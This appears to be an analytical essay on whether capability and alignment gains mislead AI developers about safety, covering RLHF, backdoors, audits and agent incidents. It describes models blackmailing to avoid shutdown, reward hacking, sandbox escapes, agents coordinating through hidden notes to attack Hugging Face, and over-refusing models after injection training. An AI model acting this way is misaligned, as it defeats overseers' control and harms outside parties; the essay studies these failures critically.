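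Refusal was different. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency was just another measure of ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a compatible result using eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single "safety" ability explained 47% of the differences in scores, while three separate abilities explained 77%. Two of these, refusing and handling harm that depends on context, had a correlation of 0.65, so they are related but not interchangeable.

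*PropensityBench* (2025) may offer the most relevant comparison for the alignment bonus. It measured how readily models acting as agents take unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and compared the results with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Those ratings are based on which answers users prefer, and RLHF trains models to satisfy similar preferences. The correlation between rating and safety was only about 0.10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the models most prone to unsafe actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to them. If this pattern is general, a rise in a model's user ratings should barely change estimates of how safely it will act.

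*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also studied agents, comparing models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behavior in other tests. Models with higher scores completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios designed to elicit them (−0.44 across 21 models). When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out −0.44.

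The study is exploratory, and it shows how small samples can mislead. Two of its safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off vanished across 18. Its more useful finding may be that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The companies' training choices might explain this, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

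### When failure counts as safety

Some safety scores have the opposite fault and rate a model as safer for being incapable. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, but it was also among the weakest on graduate-level science questions. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show how much of its apparent safety came from refusing rather than failing.

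The same confusion appears in data that researchers have used to train models for safety. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the public version of the human feedback that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. In the harmlessness part, the reply that workers didn't pick as the more harmful one counts as the harmless choice. The auditors read a random tenth of these choices and sorted them by what the model had actually done:

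- In 11.8%, the reply was acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the model was merely unhelpful. It misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
- In 43.7%, the reply was harmful, and had won only because the other one was worse.

Despite these figures, the data may still be useful, because a preference model can learn from two bad replies if one is clearly worse. The figures also depend on the auditors' own judgments of the replies, and they may not describe what companies use now, since the dataset dates from 2022. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models, and that a model could learn from it to fail on purpose when a request looks dangerous. A preference model trained on this data could give high harmlessness scores to replies that no one would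 call safe.

Capability gains can make safety scores misleading in either direction. Better reasoning can improve a model's bias score without making the model less biased, and greater competence can worsen its AgentHarm score without making it more willing to do harm.

### Good components and safe systems

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that many current approaches to AI safety, such as alignment training, benchmarks and filters, "confuse safety and improving functionality". (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories.) They draw on safety science, the study of how accidents happen in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They take its central lesson to be that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate it, the organisation that runs it and the setting in which they use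 it. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so better benchmarks would not satisfy them.

One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and told regulators that its success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. The subsystem could have performed just as well in the tanker whether or not it was safe in an airliner.

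The Boeing case fits the critique imperfectly. Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's conduct to business pressure, so the company may have found the argument convenient without being persuaded by it. They offer accidents as analogies and don't measure what AI developers believe. They also dismiss questions about hypothetical future AI, the danger that worries Karnofsky and many others who make similar arguments. But their point about evidence applies to both kinds of risk. A model's good record as a chatbot may be weak evidence that it's safe when a company gives it control of other software.

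### When better performance is better alignment

So far, safety has meant something separate from doing what people ask. A performance gain is much better evidence that a model understands what its users want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of models that have come to understand their users better show a gain, and only 40% of those that haven't. A gain would then raise the chance of better understanding from 50% to 69%.

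This kind of understanding once seemed hard to achieve. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a 2019 debate among prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, about whether AI could ever learn human values. At the time, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulations. One program, for example, played millions of games of Go against itself. Language models instead learn from human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people value. Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models depend on the models having learned this, since a model can't follow an instruction to be harmless unless it knows what "harmless" means.

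Ren and colleagues use the word "alignment" in roughly this sense. They saw its high correlation with capability as a reason to doubt that alignment is a separate safety problem. A more optimistic reading of the same result is that part of the problem gets easier as models improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog essay that presents its author's intuitions, also says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on measures that include obeying the developer's written specification. It adds that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. Developers also improve their alignment training between models, so the fact that alignment and capability rise together doesn't show that capability produced the better behaviour.

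A model may also understand what people want without acting on it. For example, it may know that flattery misleads people and still flatter them. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise moral considerations, but worse on sycophancy tests, which measure how they behave. They also did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which scores a model's conduct in text-based adventure games (−0.50), although those scores varied little. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may be more likely than tests of behaviour to measure ability, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking each test.

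### Leike and Hubinger on today's models

The most detailed case for optimism is Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". A year earlier, companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike feared that more of this training would make models behave worse, and wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about it. He now says the memo "didn't age well".

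Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. One model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. Another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period. He calls auditing very imperfect but the best measure available.

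One objection is that the models may look better aligned because they have become better at recognising tests. Leike replies that Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and that the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the progress in alignment. He doesn't claim to know whether this holds for other companies' models.

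He was also encouraged by how little work the repairs took. Anthropic made some training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour in tests fell to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The repair is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of general safety, because a model trained against a behaviour is likely to pass a test for it even if it would misbehave elsewhere. If such training raised the share of unsafe models that pass the test in the opening example from 30% to 80%, a pass would raise the chance that the model is safe only from 50% to 53%. Experimenters have trained models that pass some safety tests and fail others.

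Leike's confidence comes from tests of behaviour, which the critique says developers neglect. He doesn't cite better performance as evidence of safety, but it matters in another part of his argument. He thinks models are close to being able to do alignment research as well as people can. People would then need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. They could read and check the model's work because it would be at a human level in their own field. He argues that if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this model could too.

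He acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can understand what today's models do. His team also made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to score, and much of research consists of such tasks. A commenter on the post sees a larger problem in the possibility that copies of one model share the same subtle misjudgements, leaving nobody to notice them. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because they make different ones.

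In his November 2025 memo, Evan Hubinger shares Leike's good opinion of current models. He also expects companies to succeed at training away misbehaviour that they can easily detect. But he thinks success with these models would be likely even if alignment were very hard, so it is only weak evidence that the problem is easy. He says the evidence so far hasn't ruled out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme was.

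He gives separate reasons for supervision and for motives. Today people can usually read a record of what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable. They may have no reliable way to check a system smarter than they are, and he says developers haven't really faced that situation yet. Developers have seen models behave well for the wrong reasons, but these cases were easier to detect because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words and researchers could provoke the misbehaviour with invented scenarios. More capable models may hide their motives better.

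Hubinger is most worried about long-horizon reinforcement learning, which would train models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as someone running a company does. Gaining resources and influence helps with almost any such goal, so the training could reward a desire for power. A model with goals of its own would then have a reason to act aligned until training ended. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%, and it is still his greatest concern. Developers had done little training of this kind when he wrote, so he thinks we can learn almost nothing about its effects from the good behaviour of existing models.

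Leike and Hubinger both think that today's models are fairly well aligned, that supervising superhuman systems is an unsolved problem, and that automated alignment research is a good plan. One disagreement is about how far recent success extends. Leike takes the progress of 2025 as solid evidence that developers can keep misalignment under control while they expand reinforcement learning. Hubinger thinks the most dangerous kind of reinforcement learning has barely begun.

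They also disagree about what people must solve before handing the work over. Leike thinks a trustworthy human-level automated researcher would be enough, and that people can build one by gradually improving existing models. Responding to the general plan, not Leike's later post, Hubinger argues that making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first. He expects alignment research to still need a lot of human work when those problems arise, and fears that a race between companies could leave too little time for the automated researcher to finish, so he wants people to work on the hard problems now. Much depends on whether models become reliable alignment researchers before or after they learn to hide their faults from the people checking them.

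## Training that improves visible behaviour while failures remain

Training can hide a model's faults even if the model has no tendency to hide them itself. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but they can't fix problems they don't see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers may fix some errors, but they also stop their programs from reporting others. The dashboard looks better, while customers have as much trouble as before and probably more over time.

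Wentworth thinks RLHF works like this incentive scheme. Raters reward what looks good to them, so training favours faults that people systematically overlook. His real-world example is the robot gripper that only seemed to grasp an object. He expects RLHF to fix some problems and make the rest far less visible, so he calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. He adds that this can happen even with less capable models, because raters' mistakes shape the training whether or not the model understands them.

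Bai and colleagues conceded in 2022 that RLHF doesn't penalise errors too subtle for raters to notice. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that it also turns noticeable faults into unnoticeable ones.

In an invented example, a model has 100 faults, and testers can notice 80 of them. Training removes 65 of the 80, hides 10 from testers and leaves 5 as they were. The model now has 35 faults, a real improvement of 65%. But testers see only 5 faults, which suggests an improvement of 94%, and the number of hidden faults has risen from 20 to 30. If training had removed those 10 faults instead of hiding them, the real improvement would have been 75%, but testers would still have measured 94%. A developer who counts only visible faults can therefore be overconfident even if training hides nothing.

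Some faults stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works as promised, and its owner publishes it without asking whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have needed decades to reveal the harm. RLHF didn't cause either problem, but neither would show up in a rater's score.

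One objection is that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth agrees, but replies that the problems often come out only after a disaster, and that humanity survived because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

Wentworth offers analogies but no measurements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the effect in two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

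Wen and colleagues hired 35 people online to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The judges saw answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

The study used three reward signals. Two were preference models for reading, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each program, which imitated how the students tended to check code.

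| Task and reward signal | Rise in answers that judges accepted | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

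The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Judges accepted more answers in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The judges were still trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the weak reward signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

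The result matters for the alignment bonus because developers often measure usefulness by asking people which answers they prefer. In this experiment, approval rose by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in accuracy, so a developer relying on approval would have recorded a bonus that mostly did not exist. Wen and colleagues warn that developers might not catch this mistake by reading a few examples, since the answers could mislead them too.

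Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the original code cut them to 482 during RLHF, so the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. The preference models didn't receive the passage at all, so they couldn't reward the model for being right. These bugs left the model with little to learn except how to argue well for a guess.

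When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, accuracy rose together with the reward. However, they repeated only one of the three experiments, the one based on Chatbot Arena votes, and used no human judges. They also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they cut the passages again but kept these other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The programming experiment had the same fault to a lesser degree, with about 30% of problem descriptions cut short. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

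Wen and colleagues reply that common training software shortens text in the same way, and that busy people can't check long documents either. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of poor supervision, but they presented it as a study of ordinary RLHF, and their figures are probably too high for that. The critics think RLHF does give models an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this study shows how strong that incentive is.

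### Faults that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave, for example by writing subtly insecure code, only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then trained the models further on good answers and applied RLHF and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that these methods could fail to remove the planted behaviour even when combined. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising the trigger, and so left a "false impression of safety".

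The experiment showed that safety training can miss a planted fault, but not that ordinary training produces such faults. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Earlier researchers had used a detector that examines a network's internal activity to pick out a sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3% (guessing would give 50%). Wen and colleagues tested a similar detector on models they had trained with RLHF, and it did little better than guessing.

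Anthropic then studied a fault that training could produce by itself. In November 2025 it reported that after learning to cheat on real coding tasks, a model began to misbehave in many other ways, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model had received information about how to cheat.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 of the company's own training environments, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat in. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model made unauthorised attacks on outside companies to get the answers. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

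The model nevertheless appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. One of the researchers said that normal tests of behaviour made it very hard to tell that anything was wrong. The team found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, so its good behaviour was not necessarily deceptive. It seems to have behaved well when it had no reward to pursue, which was mostly the case in ordinary tests.

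Qi and colleagues deliberately left out the safeguards that Anthropic normally uses against cheating, and they call the result a plausible picture of training without them. The attacks all took place in simulations. The model learned from tasks with flawed scoring, whereas Wentworth was writing about human approval, but in both cases the training signal rewards results for looking right.

In OpenAI's tests, how honest a model was depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one training run, reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to follow the grader's preferences, while its response to other authorities changed much less. OpenAI took these measurements before safety training, so they don't describe a finished product. But if the tendency survives safety training, a high honesty score may partly reflect the model's guess about what the test rewards.

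Safety training can also introduce a fault. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses defences against prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In the paper's leading example, a model trained to reject such instructions rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. In a different set of attacks, it obeyed planted requests to delete user accounts 78% of the time, whereas the model refused them before this training.

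The trained models were also less useful. They failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model, so any false sense of security here does not come from an alignment bonus.

Li and Zhao think the usual way of scoring safety is partly responsible. Suppose two agents complete the same task, but one uses access to a single folder and the other uses access to the user's whole account. If the score records only whether each agent refused or complied, both get the same mark, although one took far more access than it needed. In their view, the harm in an agent's action depends on what the user authorised, and the text the model reads doesn't contain that information. They conclude that training can't make agents safe, and that other software must enforce limits on what agents do. This conclusion is sweeping for a short position paper built on three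 earlier studies, but a reader could reject it and still accept their criticism of the score.

### What testing has caught and missed

Some tests do find dangerous models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of the harmless ones. The paper concludes that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal anything, so the result applies to models that are easier to catch.

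In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.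 Anthropic now describes the fault as biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

These incidents are a problem for Leike's optimism, which rests mainly on automated audits. The incidents didn't involve the Claude models he described, so he may still be right that those models improved. But the incidents suggest that a good audit result is a less reliable guide to how a later model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic had never tested its models in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

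The incidents are weaker support for Wentworth. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour and described them in earlier system cards, so its training hadn't hidden the fault completely, but the company misjudged how much damage the fault could do. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs. If the training had rewarded it directly, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but its rate didn't rise.

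Researchers also keep finding new kinds of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up the experiments in which models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, and adds cases of frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Blackmail has nearly disappeared from tests of Claude models, and the newer cases are a reason not to treat that as evidence about other failures.

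### Repairs that work on new tests

If training only teaches a model to pass a particular test, most of the improvement should disappear on tests that the training didn't use. Anthropic checked for this in an August 2026 study in which Claude did the alignment research. Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Working on one at a time, it searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested the result.

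Anthropic measured success by the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. A rise from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on.

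Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception in a small open model. Methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, but the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals as Claude could, and Anthropic doesn't treat the two results as directly comparable.

Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Its method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calls it about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's normal alignment procedure.

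These results fit the view that many faults are real, measurable and fairly easy to reduce. They are hard to explain if alignment training only hides faults from the test in use. But benchmarks for the same failure may have the same gaps, and a fault too rare or too new to have a benchmark couldn't appear in the results. Anthropic acknowledges this. It also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of Claude's research, and can't be certain that it found them all.

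A larger uncertainty is whether the repairs last, because Anthropic didn't test whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In work by Qi and colleagues, such training caused a model with no record of unauthorised attacks to start making them, so a repair made early in development might not last until release.

The study doesn't show an alignment bonus, either. Anthropic rejected any method that reduced general ability on a chosen set of tests, so the methods it kept were bound to have little or no measured alignment tax. They might still have damaged abilities that the tests didn't measure.

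Evidence about the behaviour behind the break-ins is similar. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was a simulation, so the results don't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

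### Whether several methods are safer than one

Developers use more than one safety method, so one might catch a fault that another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines this approach, known as defence in depth. If ten independent methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the nine extra methods add no protection and the chance is still 10%.

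Combining methods loses most of its benefit even when their failures only partly overlap. In another invented example, three methods each fail 10% of the time, and a condition that defeats all three accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points. All three then fail together about 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent.

One paper compares seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. For example, models might become deceptive early in their development, or judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. The paper finds RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. It finds the same five weaknesses, plus vulnerability to collusion between AI systems, in two other methods that require few extra resources to add to current training. One replaces human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and the other uses a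 weaker system to supervise a stronger one.

The overlap is a problem for anyone who hopes that commercial incentives will make AI safe. RLHF appeals to companies because it makes models more helpful and less embarrassing, and the other two methods cost little to use. But all three build on the same kind of base model and depend on someone recognising good answers, so a company that chose its methods for their alignment bonus could end up with several that fail together. The methods with the fewest shared weaknesses would cost far more or produce less capable systems. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed type of system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

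The paper also finds a less resource-intensive combination, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a network's internal activity directly, and doesn't depend on people being able to judge every answer. Together they cover every condition except the one in which a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general model, or that it combines well with representation engineering.

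The comparison is theoretical, and the paper calls it highly exploratory. It mostly records whether a method is vulnerable to a condition, not how likely the condition is or how often the method would fail. It also leaves out monitoring and testing, which might fail for different reasons. Anthropic checked its own monitors after the break-ins and found that those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. But Anthropic says that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and its new monitors that block actions as they happen, would have stopped it.

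### Weighing concealment against the benefit

Defenders of RLHF reply that models without it behave worse. A highly capable model with no alignment training might tell anyone who asked how to make a bomb or spread disease. InstructGPT's gain in accuracy over GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising was also real. Even Li and Zhao exempt ordinary chatbots from their criticism. When the text itself would be harmful, a model that refuses to write it prevents the harm. Defenders therefore weigh RLHF's concealment of failures against a real benefit.

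A commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly objects that Wentworth writes as though fixing problems by trial and error either works for AI or doesn't, which leaves no room for RLHF to turn a failure into a success. The commenter thinks trial and error can work to varying degrees, so research on RLHF might be enough to prevent failure in some moderately difficult cases. In others, it might reveal failures early enough for people to develop something better.

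Wentworth answers that companies will train away noticeable problems anyway, because their customers complain and their engineers report bugs, so alignment researchers who help them will seldom change the outcome. He also thinks trial and error is almost certain to fail for AI as capable as humans, and the commenter doubts that his examples justify that much confidence. Much of their disagreement is about how alignment researchers should spend their time. A company deciding whether to release a model with or without RLHF faces an easier question, and Wentworth's argument gives it little reason to choose the version without.

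The benefit depends on how widely the company then deploys the model. In the example at the start of this section, training reduced the model's faults from 100 to 35. If every fault does equal harm, and harm grows in proportion to use, the trained model does less harm overall unless the company deploys it about three times as widely as it would have deployed the untrained one. Testers who see 5 faults where they used to see 80 may well recommend deploying it even more widely.

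## Whether developers have become more confident

A tester who recommends wider deployment because a model shows fewer faults may be right that the model is safer, so the recommendation alone doesn't show complacency. Supporting the critique requires evidence that AI developers have come to believe safety is nearly solved, that they have become less careful, and that performance gains caused both changes. The first two need separate evidence because developers can work as hard as ever while believing safety is nearly solved, or cut corners while expecting the worst.

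Company statements are poor evidence of what developers believe, because companies have reasons to sound both confident and responsible. Someone lowering a risk estimate or leaving a job is better evidence.

Developers' care is hard to measure because the right amount depends on the danger. If a company doubles its safety work while its models become five times as likely to cause a serious accident, its precautions have fallen behind the danger, but it hasn't become complacent, as the critique claims developers do. A drop in testing hours doesn't necessarily show complacency either, since the company may have found a quicker way to test.

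The link between developers' confidence and their models' performance is the hardest part to show. The ideal evidence would be a memo, written before a release, in which a developer cites a model's usefulness as a reason to skip a safety check.

### Two researchers who became less worried

Transformer reports two cases of growing confidence. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough to keep AI under human control. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

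Garriga-Alonso argues that models understand human values fairly well from human writing. They learn this as base models, before alignment training, so it can't be a bonus from that training.

He also thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He believes no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth so far.

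Dalrymple is hopeful about using weaker, well-aligned models to supervise stronger ones, particularly because today's models are more aligned than he expected. This is closer to the critique, since the good behaviour of current systems makes him less worried about later ones. Guest and colleagues warned that people might judge today's systems correctly but generalise too far from them. But Dalrymple bases his hope on how well aligned the models are rather than how useful they are.

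Garriga-Alonso's departure slightly reduced effort and resulted directly from a belief about safety, but it was one researcher's decision about his own time. Neither man decides what an AI company tests or releases, and both formed these views before the incidents of summer 2026.

Because the article is about reassurance, it naturally features people who feel reassured, but some of the others it quotes are pleasantly surprised and still worried. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods for supervising advanced AI have worked better than he expected, but that people have put less effort into them than he had hoped. He expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees that models pick up humanlike motives from human text, yet he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Leike and Hubinger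 also think well of current models but worry about later ones. Finding out how common Garriga-Alonso's view is among developers would require asking a large group of them the same questions year after year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Garriga-Alonso's argument about learning from failure depends on developers noticing their failures and correcting them in time. OpenAI had several chances to do so in mid-2026. That August, it published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

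The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet. It also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so it could measure their full ability. The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store from which they could install software.

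| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a task that needed files from the internet, tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. |
| 12–13 May | Other agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, asking for files. |
| 26 May | By this date agents had got online through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents using the notes and getting forbidden internet access. |
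| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to these agents and their message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory. Staff discovered the administrator access and took the system offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
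| 8–9 July | Agents found a new way to leave notes, and got online through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to the break-in. |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

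Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

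One of the three investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Researchers who study dangerous AI and have no product to sell can evidently underestimate it too.

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents taking a hacking test were passing messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. The critique would predict that staff trusted the agents because they behaved well, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen them misbehave. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

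Poor communication was part of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance in early July, though on-call staff had traced it more than a week earlier. Familiarity may also have contributed, since OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and testing, and people who often see agents cheat may stop treating it as an emergency, especially if it has never done serious harm outside the company. That would be a form of complacency, but it would come from getting used to bad behaviour rather than from the good performance described in the critique.

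### Whether good results led to weaker containment

The critique would be much stronger if OpenAI had loosened its containment because its models did well on alignment tests, which a risk assessment from before the attack could show. OpenAI's own explanation of its controls suggests the reason was convenience instead. The company says the controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time, since some work needed web browsing or software packages. Many jobs shared one Artifactory credential by design, and agents in separate sandboxes used it to read each other's notes.

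OpenAI's models seem to have become too capable for the controls it already had. In this explanation, OpenAI doesn't cite good alignment results or describe relaxing its controls.

OpenAI's use of a sandbox implies some distrust of the agents, because it had switched off its usual safeguards and was relying on the sandbox to contain them. But it may have assumed that the agents wouldn't try very hard to escape. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, which suggests that it had expected better behaviour. That expectation could have come from alignment tests, from the good record of its commercial models, or from never having had a disaster on this scale.

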